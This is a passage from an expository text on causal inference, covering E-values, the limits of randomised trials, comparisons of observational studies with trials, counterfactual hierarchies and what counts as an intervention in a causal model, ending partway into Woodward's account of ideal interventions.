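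Roth mentions two alternatives that avoid the test. Simon Freyaldenhoven, Christian Hansen and Jesse Shapiro adjust for the difference in trends with a variable, much like a negative control, that the hidden factors affect but the treatment does not. Ashesh Rambachan and Roth calculate how much larger the later differences would have to be than the earlier ones to overturn a conclusion.

### Sensitivity analysis

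Rambachan and Roth's method is an example of sensitivity analysis, in which a researcher works out how badly an assumption would have to fail to change the result, rather than testing whether the assumption is true. The E-value, a popular measure for unmeasured confounding, builds on a bound from *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2015).

Suppose exposed people get a disease twice as often as unexposed people, a risk ratio of 2, but the exposure does nothing. A hidden factor must then account for the whole difference. Let the factor be B times as common among exposed people, and let it multiply the risk of disease by G. It distorts the comparison most if every exposed person has it, in which case a share 1/B of unexposed people do. If r is the risk without the factor, the exposed have risk Gr, and the unexposed have an average risk of r(1 + (G − 1)/B). The ratio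 of the two is

B × G / (B + G − 1).

Ding and VanderWeele prove that this bound holds for any confounder, whether it is one factor or many, and whatever values it takes. For confounders with more than two values, B is the largest risk ratio between the confounder and the exposure, and G is the largest risk ratio between the confounder and the disease.

The E-value is the strength needed if B and G are equal. Writing E for both and R for the observed risk ratio, the bound gives E²/(2E − 1) = R, and therefore

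E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. A hidden factor that all exposed people and 29% of unexposed people have, and that multiplies the risk by 3.41, would produce this ratio even if the exposure had no effect. Either number can be smaller than 3.41 if the other is larger. For example, a factor that is 2.5 times as common among the exposed would need to multiply the risk by at least 6. If the factor is at most twice as common among the exposed, or at most doubles the risk, it can't fully explain the observed ratio, however large the other number is.

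*Inverse Confounding Analysis* gives a real example, in which formula-fed infants died of respiratory disease 3.9 times as often as breastfed ones.

The E-value is 7.26 in the example that *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) takes from an earlier paper on the method. The example also considers mothers' smoking, which at the assumed strength is too weak a confounder to explain the whole difference.

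The main criticism of the E-value is that it only restates the risk ratio on another scale. Two studies with a risk ratio of 2 both have an E-value of 3.41, even if one adjusted for every known risk factor and the other for none. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that it takes a stronger confounder to overturn a larger association, but this does not make a strong confounder unlikely. A poorly designed study may find a large association because its confounding is severe.

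Defenders of the E-value usually reply that it is meant to inform judgement rather than replace it. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that data provide no evidence about an unmeasured confounder, so someone who knows the subject has to decide what is plausible. The E-value gives that person a specific strength of confounding to consider. If the strongest known risk factor for a disease only doubles the risk, an unknown one that multiplies it by 3.41 may seem unlikely. This defence is fair, but it means that an E-value is of little use without such a comparison.

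The comparison should cover all the remaining confounders together, since several weak ones can add up to a strong one. But the E-value describes a worst case, so a real confounder of that strength would often explain only part of the association. *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) presents a method that requires one fewer guess about the confounder than Ding and VanderWeele's and gives tighter bounds in some experiments.

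Small effects are the easiest for bias to explain away. According to *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018), a risk ratio of 1.3 has an E-value of 1.92, while a ratio of 1.1 has an E-value of only 1.43. The E-value covers only confounding. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) shows that errors in recording the outcome can explain away a risk ratio of 1.1 if they inflate it by a factor of 1.1, as could happen if doctors examined exposed patients slightly more often and so found more of their disease.

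## What randomised experiments can and cannot check

An experimenter who assigns a treatment by lottery knows why each person received it. In a structural causal model, the lottery replaces the function that determines treatment with a random draw that is unrelated to anything else about the participants. Motivation, income and frailty can then differ between the groups only by chance, even if nobody measured them. Unconfoundedness therefore holds by design, and so does overlap, because everyone had a chance of ending up in either group.

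### Telling apart graphs that fit the same records

The diet records fitted two graphs equally well: the fork Z ← X → Y, in which diet (X) affects body mass (Z) and cholesterol (Y), and the chain Y → X → Z, in which high cholesterol leads people to diet. Suppose an experimenter can set cholesterol with a drug that does nothing else. Under the fork, neither diet nor body mass responds. Under the chain, 36.8% of people with Y set to 1 take up the diet, so

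P(Z=1 | do(Y=1)) = 0.368 × 0.6 + 0.632 × 0.4 ≈ 0.474.

| | Fork | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting (X = 1) when Y is set to 1 | 20% | 36.8% |
| Dieting (X = 1) when Y is set to 0 | 20% | 9.7% |
| Z = 1 when Y is set to 1 | 44% | 47.4% |
| Z = 1 when Y is set to 0 | 44% | 41.9% |

The number of people the trial needs depends heavily on which outcome it measures. It would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in body mass, but about 35 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference in diet.

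A difference between the groups would refute the fork. If the trial is large enough, finding no difference would refute the chain, because the records determine how large a difference the chain predicts. A trial of the diet itself would distinguish all three equivalent graphs, because changing the diet would affect both health measures under the fork, only body mass under Y → X → Z, and only cholesterol under Z → X → Y.

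### What the lottery leaves open

Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but they can become different if people drop out. Suppose a job-training programme has no effect, and 60% of people in each group find work. All the trainees answer the follow-up survey, but half of the jobless people in the control group do not. Among the controls who reply, 75% have work, so the programme appears to lower employment by 15 percentage points. The experimenter can see that a fifth of the control group is missing but not whether those people found work. If all of them did, the control group's true rate is 80%, and if none did, it is 60%. Without further assumptions, the effect could be anywhere from −20 points to zero. Even equal dropout rates could bias the comparison, because different kinds of people might leave each group.

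The usual analysis also assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Wang, Richardson and Robins give the example of a vaccine, where a person's risk of infection depends partly on whether the people around them are vaccinated. Competition for jobs can also violate the assumption. If 1,000 jobseekers compete for 600 vacancies and half of them are trained, 70% of the trained and 50% of the untrained might find work. The estimated effect is 20 percentage points, but training everybody would still leave 600 people in work. An experimenter can look for such interference by training most jobseekers in some randomly chosen towns and few in others, then checking whether untrained people are less likely to find work in the towns where more people were trained.

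Finally, a trial measures the effect only on its own participants. The National Supported Work demonstration, an American trial from the 1970s, offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that its evaluators found a large effect on women's earnings, a significant one for men who had been addicted to drugs, and almost none for young people. The estimate for men also depends heavily on which men an analyst includes. It is $886 a year for one sample of 722 men, but $1,794 for the 445 of them whose earnings in 1974 are known. Randomisation does not establish which of these estimates would apply in another city. To apply a result there, a researcher has to assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond the same way.

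### LaLonde's test of observational methods

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used the training trial to test how well economists could estimate the effect of training without a randomised experiment. He kept the trial's trainees but replaced its control group with people from national surveys. If the standard methods of adjusting for differences between the two groups worked, they would give roughly the same answer as the trial.

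They mostly did not. With the real control group, all seven of his regression methods gave estimates of around $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey groups, the estimates varied widely and were often large and negative. The men in the surveys had earned far more than the men in the trial, averaging about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000.

Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 1999. They used propensity scores to discard survey members who did not resemble the trainees, and their estimates came close to the trial's. Imbens and Xu have since reanalysed that version of the data with a range of modern methods, some of which use machine learning. After adjustment for background characteristics, the results were:

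| Source of comparison group | People included | Trial estimate | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Population Survey | All | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the trial |
| Current Population Survey | Only comparable people | $1,911 | All close to the trial |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | All | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | Only comparable people | $306 | All negative |

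The negative estimates in the last row are too imprecise to differ significantly from $306. Still, an analyst who had only the first survey would have been much more confident in these methods than one who had only the second.

Imbens and Xu think the success with the first survey may have given researchers false confidence. They used 1975 earnings as a negative control, because the training came later and could not have affected them. Every method produced a large negative "effect" on those earnings when survey members served as controls, even after they restricted the analysis to comparable people. This suggests that the main estimates may be biased but doesn't prove it, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings and the negative control analysis cannot.

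The estimates for individuals also differed widely, even though the averages agreed. Estimated effects for people with different characteristics ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data, and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full Current Population Survey as the comparison group. A benchmark trial can therefore show that an average effect estimated from observational data is about right without showing that the assumptions behind the estimate hold.

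### Imitating trials with medical records

LaLonde had only one trial, so it is hard to tell whether a method that matched its result was good or just lucky. The RCT-DUPLICATE project made the comparison many times. In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss used insurance claims to imitate 30 completed trials of medicines and two that were still running. For each trial, they looked for patients in the records who would have qualified for it, and compared treatments and outcomes similar to the trial's.

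The correlation between the trials' results and those from the records was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could imitate closely with the records and 0.53 for the other 16, according to Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* The team decided what counted as a close imitation after the fact, so these figures may somewhat overstate the difference between the two groups.

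A mismatch need not mean that hidden confounding biased the records. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, analysed 29 of the pairs and found that the disagreements were 1.9 times as large as chance alone would produce. Three differences in design accounted for nearly all of the excess:

- Some patients started the treatment in hospital, which insurance claims do not record.
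- Some trials made patients stop an existing medicine on entry, so the results mixed the effect of stopping one drug with the effect of starting another.
- Some drugs took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often stopped taking them too early.

In such cases the trial and the records estimate slightly different effects, so both estimates could be right. But Heyard and colleagues chose these three differences from ten candidates by comparing 1,024 possible models on only 29 pairs. They call the analysis exploratory, and some of the fit may be due to chance.

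Results from a wider set of studies are less impressive. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs from 49 studies, each pairing a trial with an imitation of it. The correlation between their results was 0.58, or 0.83 among the 62 closer imitations. By the review's main statistical criterion, 79% of all pairs and 87% of the closer ones agreed, compared with about 95% if the results had differed only by chance. The imitations were almost unbiased on average, but that average combines errors in opposite directions. Their risk ratios were 24% lower than the trials' for blood clots and 20% higher for respiratory outcomes.

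It is less clear why the results disagree than how much they disagree. A July 2026 correction to *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* barely changed the overall correlation. But in the corrected analyses of individual design features, starting treatment in hospital no longer significantly predicted disagreement, while a delayed effect now did.

### Using a trial to detect hidden confounding

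When a trial and a set of records cover the same population, they can test unconfoundedness directly. Consider again the drug that doctors gave mainly to patients who were naturally resistant to a disease. Write A = 1 for patients who received it in ordinary care and Y(1) for survival with the drug. Everyone either received the drug or did not, so

P(Y(1)=1) = P(A=1) × P(Y=1 | A=1) + P(A=0) × P(Y(1)=1 | A=0).

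A trial supplies the left-hand side, which is 25%. The records show that 29% of patients received the drug and that 74% of those survived. Only the last term is unknown, and solving for it gives about 5%. The same calculation for survival without the drug completes the table:

| | Survival with the drug | Survival without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose doctors gave it | 74% | 60% |
| Patients whose doctors did not | 5% | 32% |
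| Everyone | 25% | 40% |

If unconfoundedness held, the first two rows would be the same. They are very different, so the assumption is false. For a yes-or-no treatment and outcome, unconfoundedness holds exactly when these rows match among people with the same measured characteristics, so comparing them tests the whole assumption. As with any exact equality, a match can only show that the assumption is approximately true.

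Several tests use comparisons of this type. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* compares one mean from a trial with one from observational data, so it can miss confounding that averages out across people. Hussain, Shih and Oberst (2023), in *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies*, require the two sources to agree in every subgroup, and their method identifies the subgroups where they don't. They also recommend comparing treatment effects rather than outcomes under each treatment. That makes sense when one study has healthier patients, since the outcomes would differ even if the treatment worked equally well in both.

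The test covers two assumptions at once. Internal validity means the observational study estimates the effect correctly for its own population, and external validity means the effect carries over to the other population. A mismatch shows that at least one assumption fails. For example, if patients in the trial took their pills more reliably than patients in ordinary care, the effects could differ even without hidden confounding.

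Trials often record more about their participants than databases do, which can make a test more powerful. *Assessing Estimate of CATE from Observational Data via an RCT Study* (2026) simulated a confounder that was recorded in the trial but missing from the observational analysis. Its tests grouped the trial's participants by this confounder and checked whether the observational predictions were right in each group. They detected the confounding more often than an earlier test of unconfoundedness did. However, wrong predictions within these groups do not prove confounding, because a variable that changes how well the treatment works would also cause them, even if it had no influence on who was treated.

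### Counterfactuals that experiments can reach

We can also use the table for the hospital drug to answer a counterfactual question. Among patients who received the drug, 74% survived and about 60% would have survived without it. Researchers call this difference the effect of treatment on the treated.

The calculation works because there are only two treatments. With three, the equation for each treatment would contain two unknown survival rates, one for each group of patients who received something else. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, work out in general which counterfactual probabilities follow from a causal graph and the results of all possible experiments. Their algorithm has four main steps:

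1. Draw a copy of the graph for each situation in the question, such as the one that happened and the one being imagined. The copies share the same noise terms.
2. Merge any variables that must have the same value in both situations.
3. Split the result into groups of variables that hidden common causes connect.
4. Check each group for conflicting values of the same variable. If there are none, experiments can supply the probability for each group, and multiplying and adding these gives the answer.

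If a group contains a conflict, the algorithm stops. Shpitser and Pearl prove that in that case no set of ordinary experiments could determine the answer from the graph.

A version of one of their examples shows how a graph can help. Suppose a drug X affects a symptom Y only by changing a hormone W, and a hidden factor influences both the dose people take and their symptom. A researcher wants to know how people who took dose x′ would have fared on dose x. By the graph, the answer is

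P(Y_x = y | X = x′) = Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P(y | x′, do(w)).

In one experiment, researchers set the dose and measure the hormone. In another, they set the hormone while people choose their own dose, and record both the dose and the symptom. Nobody has to take two doses at once, and the method works for any number of doses. Trials can't determine exactly what share of people a treatment helps, but they can place bounds on it.

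### Recording a choice before overriding it

An experimenter can estimate the effect of treatment on the treated more directly by finding out which treatment each person would have chosen and then randomising which one they get. This is one form of counterfactual randomisation, which Elias Bareinboim, Andrew Forney and Pearl introduced in 2015. Even when there are many treatments, the experimenter can see how each one works for people who would have chosen it and for people who would have chosen each of the others.

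In the diet example's original model, Y = 1 for 70% of people assigned to the diet, whether or not they would have chosen it. In the rival model, where the diet does nothing and whatever leads people to diet also affects their cholesterol, Y = 1 for 70% of those assigned to the diet who would have chosen it and 30% of the rest. A trial that asks people what they would have chosen can therefore reveal confounding without a separate set of records from the same population, provided that they answer accurately and that being asked doesn't affect their outcomes.

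Knowing which treatment was intended may also help when nobody can run a trial. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) report strong evidence of hidden confounding in intensive-care records and propose an observational design that uses doctors' intended treatments to identify the confounders. So far they have tried it on partly simulated data with a known answer, using clinical notes in place of the doctors' own knowledge.

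### Direct effects and cross-world assumptions

Mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate variable. Suppose smoking (A) causes heart disease (Y) partly by causing hypertension (M) and partly in other ways. The natural direct effect of smoking is the average difference smoking would make to heart disease if each person's hypertension status stayed as it would have been without smoking. In symbols, it is the average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0).

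The quantity Y(1, M(0)) combines two situations, since the person smokes but has the blood pressure of a non-smoker. An experimenter can set smoking and hypertension to any chosen values, but cannot usually observe what someone's blood pressure would have been without smoking while that person smokes. Wang, Richardson and Robins give the standard solution, the mediation formula:

E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ_m E[Y | A=1, M=m] P(M=m | A=0).

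To use it, an analyst must make a cross-world assumption. Under this assumption, whether people would have hypertension if they did not smoke is unrelated to how they would fare if they smoked and had their blood pressure set to a given level.

A deliberately extreme example shows why ordinary trials cannot check this. Suppose that nobody gets heart disease without smoking, that smoking gives everyone hypertension, and that every smoker with hypertension gets heart disease. Two models differ only in who would get the disease if they smoked but a drug prevented their hypertension:

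| Half of the population | Disease if they smoke and hypertension is prevented, model A | The same, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not have hypertension without smoking | Yes | No |
| Would have hypertension even without smoking | No | Yes |

Any trial that sets smoking, hypertension or both gives the same results in the two models. For instance, half of smokers get the disease in both models when the drug prevents hypertension. But if everyone smoked and kept the blood pressure they would have had as non-smokers, everyone would get the disease in model A and only half would in model B. The natural direct effect is 100 percentage points in model A and 50 in model B. The cross-world assumption would give 75, which is wrong in both.

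### Should scientists use assumptions they cannot test?

The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that causal inference should do without counterfactuals, largely because no data can show how one person's outcomes in two incompatible situations are related. His alternative, which Wang, Richardson and Robins describe briefly, uses only decisions, observations and their consequences. An analyst using it can still ask how many people would get heart disease if everyone smoked, but can ask about a smoker with the blood pressure they would have had as a non-smoker only if the question can be restated as one about observable results.

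Pearl replied that many counterfactuals are shorthand for testable predictions. Someone who measures the current through a resistor can use Ohm's law to say what it would have been at twice the voltage, then check the claim by doubling the voltage, as long as the resistor has not changed. This is a good answer for stable objects, but it is less convincing for a patient who has already had a heart attack, because nobody can return that patient to the earlier state.

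James Robins and Thomas Richardson take a middle position, using potential outcomes but avoiding cross-world assumptions. Their single-world intervention graphs split a treatment into the value a person would have chosen and the value an experimenter assigns, and every outcome in the graph follows from the same assignment. An analyst can read ordinary unconfoundedness from such a graph, but not the cross-world assumption behind the mediation formula. They and Wang argue that relying on untestable cross-world assumptions weakens the link between causal inference and experiments.

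Robins and Richardson also describe how a direct effect could become testable. Suppose nicotine is the only part of a cigarette that affects blood pressure, and that it affects the heart only through blood pressure. People who smoked nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of non-smokers but all of smoking's other effects. A trial of these cigarettes would find disease in everyone under model A and in half of people under model B.

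Yang and Bareinboim conclude more generally from experiments like this that an assumption linking two situations can still be testable, depending on which actions an experimenter can take. For example, the effect of treatment on the treated links two situations, yet a trial that records people's choices can measure it. Robins and Richardson's view is closer to this than it first appears, since they could describe the nicotine trial as an ordinary experiment on two separate variables, nicotine and the rest of the cigarette. Both descriptions depend on someone being able to separate the treatment's components, which is often impossible for a treatment such as a diet.

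### One missing arrow, five readings

Yang and Bareinboim use these kinds of experiment to add two levels between doing and imagining, which they number 2.25 and 2.5. At level 2.25, an experimenter can record the value a variable would naturally have taken before setting it, but must then send the same new value to everything the variable affects. At level 2.5, the experimenter can send different values to different effects, as with the nicotine-free cigarettes. The missing arrow from body mass to cholesterol in the diet graph then has five possible readings instead of three:

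| Level | What the missing arrow means | Data that can test it | A question that assumptions at this level can help to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Among people on the same diet, body mass does not help to predict cholesterol | Ordinary records | How common is high cholesterol among dieters? |
| Doing | Once an experimenter sets the diet, setting body mass too leaves the share with high cholesterol unchanged | Ordinary trials | What would happen if everyone dieted? |
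| 2.25 | The same is true among people who would have chosen the same diet and would have the same body mass on the assigned one | Trials that record natural values before changing them | How would the diet affect people who would not choose it? |
| 2.5 | The same is true when the groups depend on the body mass people would have on a different diet | Trials that send different values to body mass and cholesterol | How much of the diet's effect is direct? |
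| Imagining | The same is true for groups defined by any combination of potential outcomes | No known experiment tests all of it | What share of people would the diet help? |

Each reading includes the ones above it, so any result that refutes a weaker reading also refutes the stronger ones. But the claims that a stronger reading adds are harder to test. A graph that passes every ordinary trial may still be wrong about level 2.5, and one that passes every possible trial may still be wrong about the highest level.

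Yang and Bareinboim give an example of an assumption that no current experiment can refute. At the highest level, the missing double-headed arrow between diet and body mass means that people's choice of diet is unrelated to the pair of body masses they would have with and without it:

P(Z₀, Z₁, X) = P(Z₀, Z₁) P(X).

A trial that records choices can check body mass with the diet and body mass without it, but only separately. In the diet model, 60% of people would have Z = 1 with the diet and 40% without it, both among those who would choose the diet and among those who would not. The diet changes Z for everyone. Suppose instead that the two body masses were unrelated among people who would not choose the diet. The percentages would stay the same, but the diet would change Z for only 52% of that group. Even a trial that records choices could not tell the two models apart.

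Many counterfactual questions don't require this assumption. Yang and Bareinboim show that the level 2.5 reading is enough to derive the natural direct effect in a graph where diet affects cholesterol both directly and through body mass.

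## Which real action counts as which intervention

In a causal model, do(X = 1) means replacing the function that determines X with the constant 1 and leaving the other functions unchanged. Nobody can do exactly this to a patient, so an experimenter performs some action, such as handing out diet sheets or prescribing a drug, and someone has to decide that it counts as do(X = 1). Comparisons between models and trials usually take that decision for granted. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that under one natural way of making it, no possible experiment could refute a wrong model.

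### A prediction that cannot fail

They illustrate the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, which follow a joint bell curve. Both average 0, A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and no hidden factor influences both. The data fit B = A + noise, but they fit A = B/2 + noise equally well. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to set B to 5 and predicts that A will keep its usual distribution. Omar tries three times:

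| Attempt | A | B | Sofia's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean 2, variance 4 | Mean 0, variance 7 | Omar did not set B to 5 |
| 2 | Always 1 | Always 5 | Omar set A as well |
| 3 | Mean 0, variance 1 | Always 5 | Omar intervened correctly, and the prediction was right |

Sofia's first objection is fair. Her second may be true, but her only evidence for it is that A changed, and the experiment was meant to test whether A would change.

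Someone who believed that B causes A could argue in the same way. They would predict that setting B to 5 gives A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, dismiss the third attempt by saying that Omar must have interfered with A, and wait for an attempt that produced those numbers. Sofia's prediction is now true whichever variable causes the other, because she predicts only that if Omar sets B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, then B will be 5 and the distribution of A will not change.

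### Actions, variables, models and interpretations

To study the problem in general, Jørgensen and colleagues separate four things:

- **Actions** are what people can do in the world, including nothing. Each action leads to some distribution of raw measurements, and the framework does not assume that a causal model produced it.
- **A representation** turns the raw measurements into variables, for example by adding two kinds of cholesterol to get total cholesterol.
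- **A causal model** has a graph and, for each variable, a probability distribution given its direct causes. It must fit the records of what happens when nobody acts. An intervention replaces one or more of these distributions.
- **An interpretation** is a rule that says which of the model's interventions, if any, each action counts as.

A causal model makes predictions about real actions only once someone supplies an interpretation, which specifies which actions count as which interventions. The model is valid under that interpretation if, whenever an action counts as an intervention, the model's prediction for that intervention is correct.

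The obvious interpretation copies the mathematical definition of an intervention. An action counts as a given intervention exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. Each variable that the intervention targets has the distribution, given its direct causes, that the intervention specifies.
2. Every other variable has the same distribution given its direct causes as before.
3. The results contain no dependence that the graph rules out.

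This rule is circular. If the results contain no dependence that the graph rules out, the probability of any combination of values is the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its direct causes. The other two conditions set these probabilities to the ones the model uses to predict the result of the intervention. An action that meets all three conditions therefore always has the predicted result, and an action with any other result does not count as the intervention, so it cannot refute the model.

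Under the circular rule, every model that fits the observational records is valid, whatever arrows it has. Nothing Omar could do would rule out either A → B or B → A.

### Four reasonable requirements that lead back to the circle

Jørgensen and colleagues next ask what a better rule would look like. They list four requirements that each seem reasonable:

- If an action has the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
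- An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
- If an action creates a dependence that the graph rules out, it does not count as any intervention.

They prove that any rule meeting all four is the circular rule, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose such an action counts as an intervention d. The proof shows that the prediction for d must be right:

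1. Since the action counts as an intervention, its results contain no dependence that the graph rules out. They can therefore be split into one distribution for each variable given its direct causes.
2. Let b be the intervention that replaces every variable's distribution with the one the action produced. The model's prediction for b is then exactly what happened.
3. Add b to the interventions under consideration. The action counts as b, because the prediction for b matches the results. It also still counts as d, because adding b to the list cannot change that.
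4. Since the action counts as both, b and d must have the same predicted result. The prediction for b is right, so the prediction for d is right too.

The proof depends on b, which can change every mechanism in the model at once and so can describe any result consistent with the graph. The most useful ways to avoid the circularity limit explanations of this kind.

### Counting only perfect interventions

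An intervention is perfect if it makes a variable independent of its usual causes, as assigning its value by lottery does. It is imperfect if the variable still depends on them but in a new way. One non-circular rule counts actions only as perfect interventions. It also requires that variables the intervention doesn't target still depend on their direct causes or, if they have none in the graph, keep their usual distribution. These variables may depend on their causes in a new way, so the model's prediction can be wrong.

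Jørgensen and colleagues apply this rule to total cholesterol, which is the sum of two main components, LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it. In a simplified version, LDL and HDL are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart disease score is

score = 2 × LDL − HDL + noise.

A researcher who records only total cholesterol and the score will find that the score rises by 0.5 on average for each extra unit of cholesterol. This is because the covariance of the two is 2 − 1 = 1 and the variance of total cholesterol is 2. The model "total cholesterol → heart disease" fits these records perfectly, and it predicts that raising everyone's cholesterol by one unit will raise the average score by 0.5. Here is what happens under three actions that all raise total cholesterol by one unit:

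| Action | Change in average score | Under the circular rule | Under the perfect-intervention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | +2 | Does not count as an intervention on cholesterol alone | Counts, and refutes the model |
| Raise HDL by 1 | −1 | Does not count as an intervention on cholesterol alone | Counts, and refutes the model |
| Raise both by 0.5 | +0.5 | Counts, and agrees with the model | Counts, and agrees with the model |

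After the first action, the average score at each level of total cholesterol is 1.5 higher than before. Someone defending the model with the circular rule would conclude that the experimenter must have interfered with heart disease directly. The perfect-intervention rule doesn't allow this defense, because an intervention that shifts the score but leaves it dependent on cholesterol would be imperfect. The researcher can therefore refute the model without knowing that cholesterol has two components.

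This rule drops the requirement that an action counts as whatever intervention it behaves like, so it can reject a correct model. Suppose an experimenter assigns the diet from the running example by coin flip, but also gives everyone an appetite suppressant. Body mass then copies the diet with an error rate of 0.2 instead of 0.4. The rule counts this action as an intervention on diet alone, so the suppressant makes the correct model's prediction of 0.4 fail. The rule can't reject a correct model in this way if every available action amounts to a perfect intervention in that model.

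### Other ways out of the circle

Under a second rule, the variables that the intervention targets must have the specified distribution, and that distribution must differ from their usual one. The other variables can behave in any way that doesn't introduce a forbidden dependence. Omar's second attempt would then count as setting B to 5, and it would refute Sofia's model even if A causes B. It would also count as setting A to 1, so this rule violates the requirement that an action cannot count as interventions with different predictions.

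A correct model passes the second rule's tests if each action changes only one variable's mechanism. When actions have side effects, the rule can favour a model with the causal direction reversed. Suppose A affects B, both are 0 or 1, and they agree 60% of the time. Suppose also that every available way of setting B to a value gives A the same value 60% of the time, and that every way of setting A stops A from affecting B. The model B → A predicts exactly these results, so it passes every test, while the correct model, A → B, fails.

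For total cholesterol, no model passes under this rule. The reversed graph, in which heart disease affects cholesterol, also fits the records. It predicts that an action raising the average score by 1 will raise cholesterol by 1/6, but raising LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1 and cholesterol by 0.5, not 1/6. Since both directions fail, the problem is the choice of variables.

A third rule counts only the simplest action that achieves an intervention. Suppose someone wants to know how smoking a pack of cigarettes over a week affects the heart, and pays volunteers to do it. If the volunteers also take up rigorous exercise to protect themselves, the study no longer measures that effect, because they haven't smoked the pack in the simplest way. The volunteers can't keep everything else in their lives fixed, though, because smokers have to take smoking breaks and carry lighters.

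It is hard to say what "simplest" means. In one of the paper's examples, a person chooses at random among six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the places on the left carry a reward and the third carries a penalty, so a model predicts that "go left" brings a reward two thirds of the time. If the simplest action is the least specific one, "go left" means picking any place on the left at random, and the model is right. But if it is the one with the fewest steps, "go left" means walking to the nearest place on the left, which happens to carry the penalty, so the model is wrong. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the model, because otherwise the interpretation becomes circular again.

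Dropping either of the remaining two requirements helps less. If an action that creates a dependence the graph rules out may still count as an intervention, experiments can refute graphs with missing arrows, but not graphs with an arrow between every pair of variables. The paper also constructs a rule that depends on which interventions the modeller lists, but only to show that such a rule can exist.

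### What would it mean to intervene on body weight?

Epidemiologists had already argued over a practical version of this problem. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised studies that estimate how many deaths obesity causes for not specifying how people's body mass index would change. Exercise and liposuction, for example, could lead to different risks of death even if they brought a person to the same index. Hernán and Taubman concluded that these studies violate consistency, the assumption that a person's outcome at a given level of a cause is the same however they reached that level. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* adds that "had there been no obesity" doesn't specify whether people would lose weight from their waists or their hips, which seems to matter for heart disease.

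Critics thought this standard ruled out too much. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that states such as obesity, high blood pressure or carrying a BRCA1 gene could no longer count as causes. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to*, also complain that the other side never made clear what an intervention is. VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined if the new value of the cause, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together determine the outcome or its distribution. Under this definition, ambiguity arises when a researcher has not specified enough of that state, but researchers still have to work out how much they need to specify.

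Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) describes the smallest change that would set obesity to x while leaving intact every process that responds to obesity. It does not refer to diet, exercise or surgery. Nobody may be able to make that change, but people talk sensibly about how tyre pressure affects the ride even though nobody can change the pressure without changing the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it. Knowing the effect of obesity is also useful in practice, because a patient would have no reason to buy a drug that only reduced obesity if obesity had no effect on anything the patient cared about.

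This defines the effect of obesity within a model, but it does not specify which real actions could show the model to be wrong. Pearl addresses that question in *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (2019) and concludes that if an action affects the outcome more than do(x) predicts, much of its impact is due to side effects. On its own, this conclusion repeats Sofia's second objection. Applying it to the cholesterol example would mean attributing 1.5 points of the 2-point rise to side effects and keeping the model.

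Pearl also describes a better test that uses a variable people can manipulate. In the earlier front-door example, where smoking causes disease through tar, the formula predicts the disease rates if everyone smoked and if no one did. Nobody can directly set the tar in a person's lungs, but a trial could assign smoking. If the trial found different rates, it would refute the model and remove the basis for any claims about tar based on it. The test still requires agreement on what counts as setting smoking, which is easier than agreeing on what counts as setting tar.

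Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, distinguishes two reasons why different ways of changing a variable might give different results. The methods may have side effects, or the variable may combine components that have different effects. Pearl's reply addresses only side effects. It doesn't help with total cholesterol, because even an ideal intervention that raises it must raise LDL, HDL or some mixture, and these affect the heart differently. In such cases, Dong recommends replacing the variable with its components, unless the ambiguity is small enough to tolerate. Obesity may also need to be replaced with its components. Pearl accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which would ideally be described by a list of many factors.

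### Blaming the intervention

The philosopher James Woodward developed an influential account of what an ideal intervention is. As Dong sets it out, an ideal intervention on X for studying Y has to meet three conditions:

- It breaks the influence of X's other causes.
- It affects Y only through X.
- It is unrelated to any cause of Y that acts by a route not passing through X.

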